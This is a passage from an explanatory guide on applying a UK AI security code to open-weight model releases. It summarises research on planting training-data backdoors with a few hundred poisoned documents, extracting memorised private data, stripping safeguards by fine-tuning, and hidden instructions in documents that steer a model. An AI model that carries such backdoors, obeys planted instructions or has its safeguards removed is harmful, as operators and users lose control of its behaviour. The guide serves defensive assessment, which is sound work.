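Tools can generate the list automatically, but only from what the developer has written down. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated a bill of materials for each of the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. Every list had the structure that the CycloneDX standard requires, but the fields specific to AI, such as limitations, safety risks and environmental information, were often weak or empty. Because Erfan and colleagues produced the lists themselves, their result measures the quality of public documentation,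 not how many developers publish a list. An assessor therefore shouldn't accept a valid file as evidence for 8.1 or 8.1.1 without reading it.

### How few poisoned documents suffice

An attacker can poison a model's training data without access to the finished weights by placing documents where a developer is likely to collect them, usually on the public web. These documents can create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a trigger phrase appears in its input.

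*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) showed that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share, which would make large models hard to poison. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount.

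They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each poisoned document began with an excerpt of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

The measure of success was how much the trigger increased the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the model's output. An increase above 50 meant a noticeable breakdown. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no difference. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of that model's training data.

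Souly and colleagues then repeated the test in other settings. They continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when they increased the clean fine-tuning data for Llama from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

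The study has limits that matter for a security code. Gibberish is easy to teach and does little harm, and a subtler attack may need more documents. In the Pythia experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. The team didn't test whether backdoors planted at the start survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. They also inserted the poisoned documents themselves, so the study doesn't show how easily an attacker could get them into the training data.

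The result still changes what it takes to satisfy 5.4.1. A developer can't rely on the size of its dataset to dilute an attack, and a filter that catches most poisoned documents may not be enough. If 250 poisoned documents are sufficient, a filter that removes nine out of ten fails against an attacker who plants 2,500. The open-access organisation in the guide is more exposed than most because it accepts datasets from outside contributors. It should vet those contributors and limit how much each can add.

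### What a provenance log can and cannot detect

Provision 8.2 requires developers to record where public data came from and how they used it, because DSIT assumed they would discover poisoned data after training, "if at all". Under 8.2.1, the record should include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection.

Suppose a security researcher reports that attackers controlled a farming website for one week in March. The rural organisation searches its log for the site's address. If it collected pages from the site during that week, it knows which documents to remove and which model versions to withdraw. If it collected them in January, those pages cannot have carried the attack into its model. Without a log, it would have to guess or retrain as a precaution.

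The log is useful only once somebody knows about an attack. A poisoned page looks like any other entry, and ordinary tests of the finished model can also miss a hidden trigger. The log also does not show whether the model learned anything from the page.

The log also needs the date on which someone copied the original page. Many developers download collections that others assembled from the web, sometimes years earlier. If the developer records the day it downloaded the collection, a search for the week in March gives the wrong answer. 8.2.1 refers to when "the data was obtained", which could mean either date.

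An address and a date also don't record what the page contained. Neither 8.2 nor 8.2.1 requires developers to store a hash of each document, which would take little effort and let an investigator with a copy of the poisoned text check for an exact match.

Another gap affects developers who start from somebody else's model. The fraud detection company can log every dataset it adds, but it has no record of the base model's training text unless the original developer published one. For that text, it relies on its checks under 2.4.

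Nothing in 8.2 requires a developer to publish the log, and the recommendation in 8.1 to share documentation with operators doesn't settle whether they should receive every entry. There is a good case for publishing the log of an open release, because operators could then search for a compromised source on the day they hear about it, without waiting for a developer who may have stopped maintaining the model. For this to work well, the log has to contain hashes, because the pages at the listed addresses may have changed since they were logged.

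If the developer publishes the training data itself, outsiders can also look for suspicious text that nobody has reported yet, apply better filters as they become available, and check whether the log is accurate. They can retrain a small model without the suspect documents to see whether a strange behaviour disappears. But the developer may not have the right to redistribute copyrighted text, and it shouldn't publish personal or confidential data. Publication also shows attackers which websites the developer uses, so they know where to plant documents for the next version. A developer that can't release the data can still publish the log with hashes and leave out the entries for private sources.

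## Which obligations lose their purpose or their means once anyone can download the model?

Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer keep them secret, see how people use them or delete every copy. This affects the provisions on confidentiality (5.4.2), attacks through an API (6.2), reverse engineering (9.4), monitoring (12.1 to 12.4) and disposal (13.1 and 13.2). Most of these provisions still apply in part, usually to material the developer has kept private.

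### Confidential weights, data and keys

Provision 5.4.2 stops covering a model's weights when the developer publishes them. Until then, the developer should protect them as if it might never publish, because the tests required by 9.1 may reveal a flaw that makes it cancel the release. Cancelling would not keep the weights private if someone had already stolen them. The weights can need less protection as the release date approaches, since a leak does little harm if the tests are complete and the release is due the next day.

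After publication, 5.4.2 still covers private training data and any versions the developer has not released, such as intermediate versions saved during training, a larger model in the same family or the next update. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it kept secret the architecture, training data and methods behind its most advanced models. Even for gpt-oss, OpenAI describes the training data only as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge.

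A private signing key is neither training data nor weights, so it falls under the general duty to secure assets in 5.2. Protecting the key matters more after an open release, because an attacker who steals it can sign altered weights that recipients will accept as genuine. Altering the files is still an attack after publication, even though copying them no longer harms the developer, so the duties that protect integrity (5.2, 6.1 and 8.1.2) continue for as long as the developer offers the files.

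### Rate limits and model extraction

In a model extraction attack, the attacker sends many inputs to the developer's API, records the outputs and trains a second model to imitate them. The copy is only approximate, but it can be much cheaper than developing the original. DSIT gives access rate limits as an example of a control under 6.2, partly because they hinder this kind of reverse engineering.

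A rate limit slows extraction. Suppose an attacker needs a million answers and the API accepts ten requests a minute from each account. One account can collect 14,400 answers a day, so the attack takes about ten weeks. With 100 accounts it takes less than a day, which is why hosts also look for groups of accounts that behave alike.

With public weights, this aim disappears, since anyone can download an exact copy and has no reason to build an approximate one.

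A developer that publishes a model and also hosts it still has to meet 6.2 for the hosted service, but for other reasons. Rate limits stop one customer from overloading the servers, or from flooding a service that learns from user feedback with poisoned examples. Other controls protect what surrounds the model, such as customers' conversations and the tools the model can use. If the developer has trained the hosted version further and hasn't published the result, extraction is a threat to that version too.

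Publishing the weights also makes the hosted service harder to defend. An attacker can try thousands of malicious inputs on a downloaded copy and send only the one that works to the API, where a single request won't trigger a rate limit. Hosts of open models should therefore rely less on detecting repeated attempts than hosts of closed models.

### What a model memorises

Provision 9.4 recommends checking a model's outputs so that users cannot reverse engineer "non-public aspects of the model or the training data". Once the weights and architecture are public, this matters mainly for private training data, and the weights may contain parts of that data.

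A language model learns by adjusting its weights to predict the next token in its training text. It mostly learns general patterns, but it also memorises some passages, meaning it stores them precisely enough to repeat them word for word. Getting such a passage out of the model is called extraction. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) reports that studies measure more memorisation for rare or repeated passages, in larger models and with longer prompts.

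Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 open-weight models to measure how much of 200 books they had memorised. The researchers took a 100-token passage starting every ten characters through each book. They gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the individual token probabilities, so even if a model gives each correct token a 90% chance, its chance of getting all 50 right is only 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%.

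Most models had memorised very little of most books. On average, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of random passages from the collection that contained the books. But for the first *Harry Potter* novel, passages that met the memorisation threshold covered about 96% of the text. Starting from the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. D", the model generated nearly the whole book, with a script supplying the chapter headings. A low average is therefore weak evidence of whether a model has memorised a particular document.

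To check for false positives, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on books published after Llama's training ended. No passage came close to the threshold except copyright notices and well-known quotations.

The method also shows what an attacker gains from having the weights. The user of a hosted chatbot would need about 1,000 attempts on average to see a passage that has a probability of 0.1%, and wouldn't know which answer was the real text. Someone with the weights can run the passage through the model once and read off the probability. No rate limit applies, and the developer never learns of the test. The attacker must already have the text, so the method is better at confirming that a document was in the training data than at discovering an unknown one.

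### Recovering private details

Other attacks need much less prior knowledge. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested three open-weight models on email addresses from Enron, the energy company whose internal emails a US regulator made public. They chose 200 employees whose addresses don't follow an obvious pattern, such as firstname.lastname. Given only a name, DeepSeek-V3.1 produced the correct address for 15.5% of the employees.

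They then trained the model further on about 1,000 factual questions, such as the birthdays of little-known people, and rewarded it for correct answers. The training set contained no email addresses. Afterwards, the model produced 37.0% of the 200 addresses. The recovery rate for 100 invented employees stayed at zero, so the model had not simply become more willing to guess. It also refused as often as before, and the models kept their scores on a general knowledge test, so the checks developers usually run before a release would not have revealed the change.

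The experiment covers one type of personal data from one company. The Enron emails have also been public for years, so they may appear many times in training data, and an address that appeared only once in a private dataset is probably harder to recover. Even so, the result weakens any assurance a developer can give under 9.4. A developer may test the model before release and find that little private data comes out, but somebody else may be able to extract more after training the model on harmless facts.

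Developers may also want to protect the examples they use after the main training phase to teach a model to follow instructions, reason or refuse harmful requests. Barbero and Gu (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, recovered significant amounts of such data from open models. They compared model outputs with training examples by meaning instead of exact wording, and so found matches that earlier methods would have missed. A base model trained on the recovered data gained a meaningful part of the original model's performance. A competitor could therefore recover some of the value of a private dataset from the public weights.

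### Meeting 9.4 before release

A company that hosts its model can put a filter between the model and the customer to remove memorised text. Someone who downloads the model can run it without the filter, so an open developer has to deal with memorisation before publishing the model, by changing what it learns.

The most reliable measure is to leave confidential records out of the training data. Removing duplicates also helps, because models memorise repeated text more easily. Another method, Goldfish Loss, ignores randomly chosen tokens when it calculates the model's errors, so the model doesn't learn complete passages. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) describes it as effective against word-for-word memorisation but without a formal privacy guarantee.

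The developer is best placed to test the result because it knows which documents it used for training, while an outsider often can't tell. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) recommends testing documents that were certainly in the training data alongside similar ones that were not. If the method appears to extract the second group as well, it is unreliable. The publisher of the legal model could run this test with contracts it used for training and contracts it held back.

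*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether memorised personal data makes the weights themselves personal data under data protection law. The Hamburg data protection authority holds that large language models do not store personal data, although the law still applies to their training, inputs and outputs. The legal scholar Arga e Lima accepts that models memorise such data, but would treat a model as anonymous for parties without reasonable means to extract it. That argument is harder to make for an open release, because some people who download the weights will have the skill and equipment to extract the data.

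### What a publisher can monitor

DSIT addresses provisions 12.1 and 12.2 only to System Operators, who must log what the system and its users do and should analyse the logs for anomalies. The developer never had these duties for other people's systems, so an open release does not remove them. But if the publisher of the legal model runs a demonstration on its website, it is the System Operator of that copy and must keep logs for it.

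Provisions 12.3, on monitoring a model's internal states, and 12.4, on monitoring its performance over time, are recommendations for both Developers and System Operators. DSIT's wording leaves open whether they extend to copies the developer can't access, since 12.4 refers to developers monitoring "their models and system". No publisher could comply if this included every copy of a model it created. It is more sensible to read it as covering only the copies developers run, but then a publisher that hosts nothing has nothing to monitor, and the law firm is the only party watching its copy.

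Internal states are the values a model computes between receiving an input and producing an output. A developer can still examine them during training and testing. The law firm can also examine them on its own copy, which an API customer normally cannot do. In this respect, an open release improves security monitoring for operators with the expertise.

A publisher has to make do with indirect evidence, such as the user reports and public benchmarks that Sotiropoulos suggests.

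| Source of information | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A host's logs | Each request and answer, with its time and account | Copies that run elsewhere |
| Download counts | How often people fetched the files from one page | Who runs the model, for what purpose, and copies from other sources |
| Issue reports | Faults that users noticed and chose to describe | Faults nobody noticed, and anything an attacker wants to hide |
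| Public benchmarks | How the published version performs on known tests | Operators' own inputs, settings and modifications |

If a hidden trigger made the legal model produce gibberish, a host could see the faulty answers in its logs, find the input they have in common and identify every affected customer. The publisher would learn of the problem only if the law firm noticed and reported it, and the firm might have to withhold the input because it came from a confidential case.

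Download counts are particularly weak evidence. Cooper and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 70B was downloaded 105,029 times from Hugging Face in May 2025. A download by a company with a million customers counts the same as one by a student who never opened the file. Cooper and colleagues ran more than 3,000 extraction experiments on the 14 models, and the models' publishers could probably have seen only a few extra downloads.

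Repeating a benchmark on a downloaded model will give almost the same result every time, because the model doesn't change on its own. Its behaviour changes when users send new kinds of input, or when an operator updates the surrounding software or modifies the model. The publisher learns more from running new tests on old weights, for example when researchers discover a new method of attack.

Model documentation sometimes promises monitoring that a publisher can't provide. The model card for *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, a Microsoft text-to-speech model on Hugging Face, lists logging user requests as one of its measures against misuse. Another Hugging Face page that offers copies of the VibeVoice models, *vibevoice-models*, describes this and other measures as "baked into the released weights", although weights cannot keep a log. Software supplied with a model could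 report back to the publisher, but the law firm would have good reason to remove that function.

### Deleting what the developer still holds

Under Provision 13.1, a developer that decides to "transfer or share ownership" of a model or training data has to involve the Data Custodians and securely dispose of the assets. Publishing a model under an open licence gives others permission to use it but normally leaves ownership with the developer, so 13.1 should not apply. If it did, the developer would have to dispose of the model it had just released. The provision still applies if the developer sells the whole project or hands its private training data to another company.

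When a developer decommissions a model, provision 13.2 requires it to delete "applicable data and configuration details". The developer cannot delete these from other people's computers. It can delete its private datasets, intermediate versions and unreleased models, as Sotiropoulos also asks the open-access organisation to do. The law firm has the same duty for its own copy, including any version it has trained on its case files.

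An open developer should keep some records when it retires a model, because people may use the model for years afterwards and may need the provenance log to investigate a report of poisoned data. The developer can delete the private documents and keep the log, the hashes of the released files and the public documentation, because 13.2 does not require it to delete everything.

### Withdrawing a published model

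Microsoft released VibeVoice-TTS, which can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between four speakers, on 25 August 2025. On 4 September it deleted the larger version of the model from Hugging Face and the code from GitHub, according to *VibeVoice* (2025), a PyPI page by a user who had already backed up both. Microsoft said the next day that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It at first said the code repository was disabled "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible".

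Microsoft couldn't meet that condition, because the copies were beyond its control. The current notice in Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) records only that the company removed the code. In August 2026, almost a year after the withdrawal, the larger model was still available on Hugging Face in a version converted for a widely used software library. Another Hugging Face page offers a copy of the first re-upload, with thanks to the user who posted it. Microsoft had released the model under the MIT licence, which allows this redistribution.

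A few hours can be enough for copies to spread. In 2024, Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM 2 and soon deleted it because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media reported that several people had already downloaded it and uploaded it elsewhere. More recently, Microsoft's image model Mage-Flow disappeared from Hugging Face, and a user re-uploaded an archived copy, which Hugging Face's *Mage-Flow* describes as unmodified. Both models came from a famous company, and a small organisation that withdraws a model few people have noticed may well succeed in making it hard to find.

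Withdrawal still has some effect when copies exist. New users can no longer get the model from its official page, and software that downloads it from there during installation stops working, which may alert an operator to the problem. But users who still want the model will turn to unofficial copies, which are more likely to have been altered.

A developer that withdraws a model should remove the weights but keep the page online, with the reason for the withdrawal and the hashes of the withdrawn files. Operators can then check whether they have the affected version, and anyone who finds a copy elsewhere can at least tell whether somebody has changed it. Deleting the whole page would also remove the warning.

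## How can a developer test and protect a model that others can modify?

A developer that cannot withdraw a model has to find its weaknesses before publishing it. Provision 9.1 requires developers to test models before release, and 2.2 requires them to design systems that withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failures. They also have to analyse threats (3.1), manage the risks of functions the system does not need (3.1.2) and build technical measures to support any human supervision (4.3). Four other provisions are recommendations: those on prohibited uses (4.5), independent testers (9.2.1), unintended influence (9.4.1) and retesting after major updates (11.2).

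The developer of an open model can perform all of these duties, because none of them requires access to other people's copies. But many people will run versions that the developer never tested.

### Filters stay on the server

A hosted chatbot usually has filters as well as a main model. One filter, often a smaller model, checks each request for signs of attack or misuse. If the request passes, the server sends it to the main model, and a second filter checks the answer before the customer sees it. Customers cannot skip these checks because their requests reach the model only through the server.

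The filters are separate programs, so someone who downloads the main model's weights does not get them, and the model works just as well without them. Developers can publish the filters too, as Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have done, but operators decide whether to run them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such external safeguards as valuable to release but trivial to disable.

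A developer can also train protections into the weights, for example by teaching the model to refuse certain requests or to ignore instructions hidden in a document. These protections travel with the download, but later training can remove them, even by accident. In November 2026, the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It cites research in which further training on common, harmless datasets weakened a model's safeguards.

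### Safeguards that operators want to keep

A safeguard that operators can remove is still useful if they don't want to remove it. Suppose the other side in a negotiation sends a law firm a contract with hidden text that tells the model to report no unusual clauses. The firm will want to run a filter that catches this text because the firm is the target of the attack. But someone who wants the model to write phishing emails will switch off a filter that blocks them.

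Provisions 2.2, 4.3 and 9.4.1 are mostly meant to protect people like the law firm. A developer can meet much of 2.2 by training the model to resist malicious inputs, publishing a filter suited to the model, and supplying software that turns the filter on by default.

Under 9.4.1, developers should check that outputs don't give operators or end-users "unintended influence over the system". Operators who download a model may change anything in their own copy, so little of their influence is unintended. The recommendation still makes sense for end-users and the documents they upload. The developer can connect the model to a typical document store, plant instructions in test documents and see whether the model follows them. The developer can't test the law firm's own system, but it can publish the test cases so that the firm can run them there. Attackers will see the test cases too, though they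 can already practise on a downloaded copy.

For 4.3, Sotiropoulos suggests training the model to warn about potentially misleading outputs, and using a confidence threshold below which the software passes the answer to a person. The law firm's software has to apply the threshold, but the developer has the test data to work out a sensible value. That value may be wrong for a compressed or further trained copy, which can be more or less confident than the original. The developer should therefore tell operators in the documentation to measure it again after changing the model.

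### Threat models and unneeded functions

The developer of an open model cannot safely assume, as the developer of a hosted service can, that most attackers lack the skill or money to change the model. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors who can match the original developer. They point out that one professional team can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result for ordinary users to run. A developer should therefore work out what the most capable likely attacker could make from the weights, and assume that others will be able to download the result.

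Sotiropoulos partly addresses this in his entry on 4.5, where the threat model for the legal model includes the risk that others could fine-tune it to generate misinformation.

For 3.1.2, the most reliable measure is to leave a function out of the release, since the publisher can't disable it afterwards. DSIT's example is a system that uses only one of the input types its model can handle. If the legal model was adapted from one that also reads images, its developer may be able to remove the image-processing component before publishing. Anyone who wanted that function back would have to add a replacement.

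Most of a language model's abilities have no separate component, because the same weights handle both contract law and chemistry. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have tried to confine selected abilities to separate modules that a developer can withhold, but so far only at small scale. If an unwanted ability can't be isolated this way, the developer has to keep the model from acquiring it.

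### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model never trained on text about a dangerous subject is harder to adapt for harmful use. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on unfiltered data, while the team removed text on weapons-relevant areas of biology from the data for the others.

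A keyword search cleared about 92% of the documents in the main training phase. For the strictest version, the team discarded the rest, including many harmless documents. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents for the final training phase, and the team kept those it judged harmless. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training did.

The team measured the effect with multiple-choice questions on biology that experts consider related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered one on the removed subject and about the same on unrelated subjects.

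The team then trained the models further on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject, in up to 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times as well as models given existing protections after training. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid the protections that the team had added after training. Casper and colleagues report that the best protections added after training last only several hundred steps when outside teams attack them, although their inventors often claim thousands.

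Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information supplied at run time. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on the questions. Adding a second protection after training prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied passages. The team notes that a model relying on a supplied passage probably gives limited extra help if the user could have found the passage with the same search tool.

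The further training in the experiment took only about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, and a determined group could continue for much longer. The models were also weaker than others of their size, and multiple-choice questions don't show whether a model could help with practical work.

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works when developers remove whole fields of science, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so it is unclear whether filtering could limit hacking skills, which is a serious gap for a cyber security code.

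Removing only some hazardous material from the training data may achieve little. Before training its gpt-oss models, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous text and roughly halved the data from several biology collections. The larger model still did about as well on biology tests as a comparable OpenAI model trained without that reduction. The remaining data probably still contained most of the same facts.

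Only a developer that trains a model from scratch can use this method. The fraud detection company in the guide inherits whatever choice the developer of its base model made. It can look for a base model with documented filtering, but the documentation is often missing or brief. Casper and colleagues examined the most downloaded model family from each of ten leading organisations in 2025. Six of the ten families' reports mentioned selecting data for safety, two of them in three sentences or fewer.

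### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers modified the larger one to see how dangerous others could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that earlier safety tests had a key flaw because they covered only the version the developer released.

The team imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They produced one version of gpt-oss that almost never refused a request and trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They compared these versions with three open-weight models and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below "High" on its own risk scale.

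One biology test required long written answers about creating biological threats. The release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the version trained for biology exceeded the experts' score of about 20%. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat o3 once, by one point, and otherwise did worse. In separate tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, with web access.

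The extra training made little difference in hacking. The model trained on 264 competition challenges and still scored below o3 in every test. Neither model could break into any of the five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues mostly blame general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches too soon. Newer models may not have those weaknesses, so this 2025 result is weak evidence of what an attacker could do with an open model today.

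Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss would add little to the existing risk, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish it. They acknowledge that a real attacker might achieve more, because their training data was limited and their tools were simple. But they didn't modify the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. They also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models. If each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, the risk can become high without any single release looking unacceptable.

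### What the test in 9.1 should cover

The zero score shows why testing a model as shipped is not enough. It measured only whether the model would answer, which others could change, and not what the model could do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to account for harmful fine-tuning.

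Provision 9.1 calls for a security assessment, not a test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon, but the same reasoning applies to a model's resistance to attack. Casper and colleagues list compression, merging and pruning (removing some of the weights) among the changes that can impair a model's safety. If the law firm compresses its copy, the developer's results from testing the model against hidden instructions may no longer hold for it.

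A developer should therefore test the versions people are likely to use as well as the one it publishes. The first three rows of the table follow from the Code's duties, and the last two deal with misuse.

| Version in use | Who is likely to run it | What the developer should test |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy | Anyone with an ordinary computer | Resistance to hidden instructions and unexpected inputs |
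| Copy trained further on harmless documents | Organisations such as the law firm | The same, plus leaks of private training data |
| Copy connected to a search tool or document store | Most businesses | Whether text planted in a document can control the model |
| Copy that no longer refuses requests | People who want to misuse it | Harmful tasks it performs better than existing open models |
| Copy trained further for harmful tasks | Well-resourced attackers | The same, if the model is among the most capable |

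The developer should decide in advance which test results would stop the release, since it can't act on a bad result after release. If the model fails, the developer can retrain it, leave out a function, offer it only as a hosted service or cancel the release. Tse and colleagues would suspend the release of any model that crosses a fixed limit on dangerous capabilities.

A developer can also release a model in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first let selected security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered the model through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety tests. Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so this is a developer's account of its own release. Still, the sequence is sensible because Z.AI could have stopped at any point before publishing the weights.

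Few developers report tests of modified versions. Casper and colleagues examined ten model families and found such a report only for gpt-oss. None of the documentation mentioned a staged release. The other developers may have run tests without publishing them.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights doesn't address the real weakness. Many companies let customers fine-tune hosted models, and researchers have removed safeguards that way too, for example from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. This is a good reason to apply the wider test to hosted models that customers can fine-tune. The two kinds of release still differ, because a host can inspect the training data, close an account or end the service.

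### How far open models lag behind

The case for a worst-case test is strongest when a model can do things that no other downloadable model can. That depends partly on how close open-weight models are to the best closed ones. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that open-weight models trail by 6 to 12 months. The gap may have narrowed since then. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the abilities of leading open-weight models are increasingly at the frontier.

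If the gap is no wider than that, abilities that companies now offer only behind filters and monitoring will be available for download within about a year. Hospitals and security teams will then be able to run them on their own machines, and attackers will be able to run them without safeguards. The figures may overstate the gap for a particular dangerous task because they describe models as released, and an attacker can train an open model to bring it closer to the best closed models at that task.

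A small gap also makes test results go out of date quickly. A developer that judges its release against existing models needs a current comparison, because a model that seemed too risky in spring may be unremarkable by autumn. The warning from Wallace and colleagues about gradual increases applies here too, so the developer should also ask how much harm the model could do in absolute terms.

### What a small team can afford

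The small organisation behind the legal model can't spend a million dollars on attacking its own product, and it has little reason to. If it adapted a popular open model, anyone who wants to misuse it can already download the original, so the team only needs to check whether its own training added a dangerous ability. That is unlikely when the training data is contracts and court decisions. Tse and colleagues also recommend simpler evaluations for models well below the frontier, and cite evidence that removing safeguards makes less difference to the dangerous abilities of smaller models.

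The team still has to do the security tests in the first three rows of the table. It can make two copies of the model, compress one and train the other on harmless documents, then repeat the tests it ran on the original. These tests should need less computing power than the largest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, which used two processors for less than a day. A small team could probably rent that much. Casper and colleagues mention two toolkits for testing modified models, although neither covers every kind of change.

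Sotiropoulos suggests that developers with limited resources let volunteers help with red teaming. Volunteers can find many faults cheaply, especially when they know the subject, as lawyers would with the legal model. But if they first get the model on release day, their findings come too late to influence the decision to publish. The team should invite them to test a preview and set a deadline for reviewing their reports.

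If the team hosts the preview, it can shut it down later, but volunteers can test only the changes the service allows. If the team sends the weights to a few trusted people, they can test any modification, but one of them may leak the files. That risk is probably acceptable for a legal model of modest ability. A developer of a more capable model should use professional testers under contract, as OpenAI did when it brought in SecureBio. Volunteers who helped build the model aren't independent testers under 9.2.1, so at least some volunteers should come from outside the project.

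### When to test again

Provision 11.2 recommends treating a major update as a new model and testing it again. For an open release, this is close to a requirement, because users download the update as a new set of files and provision 9.1 requires developers to test all models they release to operators.

The Code doesn't define a major update. Tse and colleagues would have developers repeat the affected tests after any material change in the training data, the training done after the main phase, the model's architecture, its ability to use tools or act on its own, or the way the developer releases it. For example, a company might host a model for a year and then publish the same weights. The downloaded model lacks the hosted service's filters and monitoring, so tests of the service don't cover it. A standard could explicitly require new tests when a developer publishes a model's weights.

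The same rule covers people who modify a published model and pass it on, because the Code treats them as Developers. They can start from the original developer's results, particularly if that developer has published the test cases, but they have to test their own version.

### Licence bans

Provision 4.5 requires less than the licence ban that Sotiropoulos suggests. Developers only have to make end-users aware of prohibited uses, and a clear statement in the documentation is enough.

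Developers who want their model to count as open source will have a problem putting the ban in the licence. Standard open-source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow use for any purpose. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes them as fundamentally incompatible with restrictions on use. It reports that 61.4% of the top 500 models have permissive open-source licences and another 17.8% have custom licences with a use policy. A developer can keep a standard licence and state prohibited uses in the documentation, but that statement will have little or no legal force.

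Some custom licences require people who share a model to pass on its restrictions. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) describes one for a model that writes code. Anyone who shares the model or a modified version must impose the same or similar restrictions and include a model card at least as good as the original. However, Tse and colleagues cite research showing that people who upload modified copies do not reliably keep the use restrictions.

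A licence's ban on certain uses may still influence companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect, and it gives the developer grounds to complain when they ignore it. It won't stop a fraudster nobody can identify. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) concludes that such licences help express expectations about responsible use but can't control later harm on their own.

### Watermarks

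A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output, such as a slight preference for certain words, that software can detect. Sotiropoulos suggests using one to identify phishing emails written with the legal model. In many systems, the software that generates the text adds the pattern, so anyone who runs the model with different software can leave it out. Developers can also train the pattern into the weights, but Casper and colleagues explain that compressing, fine-tuning, merging or pruning the model can make current watermarks undetectable.

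Even a durable watermark would show only which model wrote a text. The law firm's letters would carry the same pattern as a phishing email written with the same model, so an email provider couldn't block every message that contained it. The provider would also need the detection software, and if the developer published that software, attackers could use it to check whether they had removed the pattern.

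Watermarks in the weights themselves have a more realistic purpose: to help investigators establish that a suspicious model is a modified copy of a particular original. Tse and colleagues say that people can defeat these watermarks with some effort, but that the marks make anonymous misuse harder. For a small publisher, a watermark is worth adding if a ready-made tool exists, but testing a compressed copy would be a better first use of limited time.

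## How do vulnerability reports and security updates work for downloaded models?

Testing before release will not find every flaw in a model. When someone finds one later, a company that hosts the model can fix its own copy and email its customers, but the publisher of an open model has to persuade people it doesn't know to replace their copies.

Five provisions on this subject are requirements. Developers must tell operators about threats they cannot resolve (3.2), publish a vulnerability disclosure policy (6.4), keep incident and recovery plans (6.5), provide updates (11.1) and plan for cases where no update is possible (11.1.1). Supporting people during an incident (10.3) and helping operators evaluate model changes (11.3) are recommendations.

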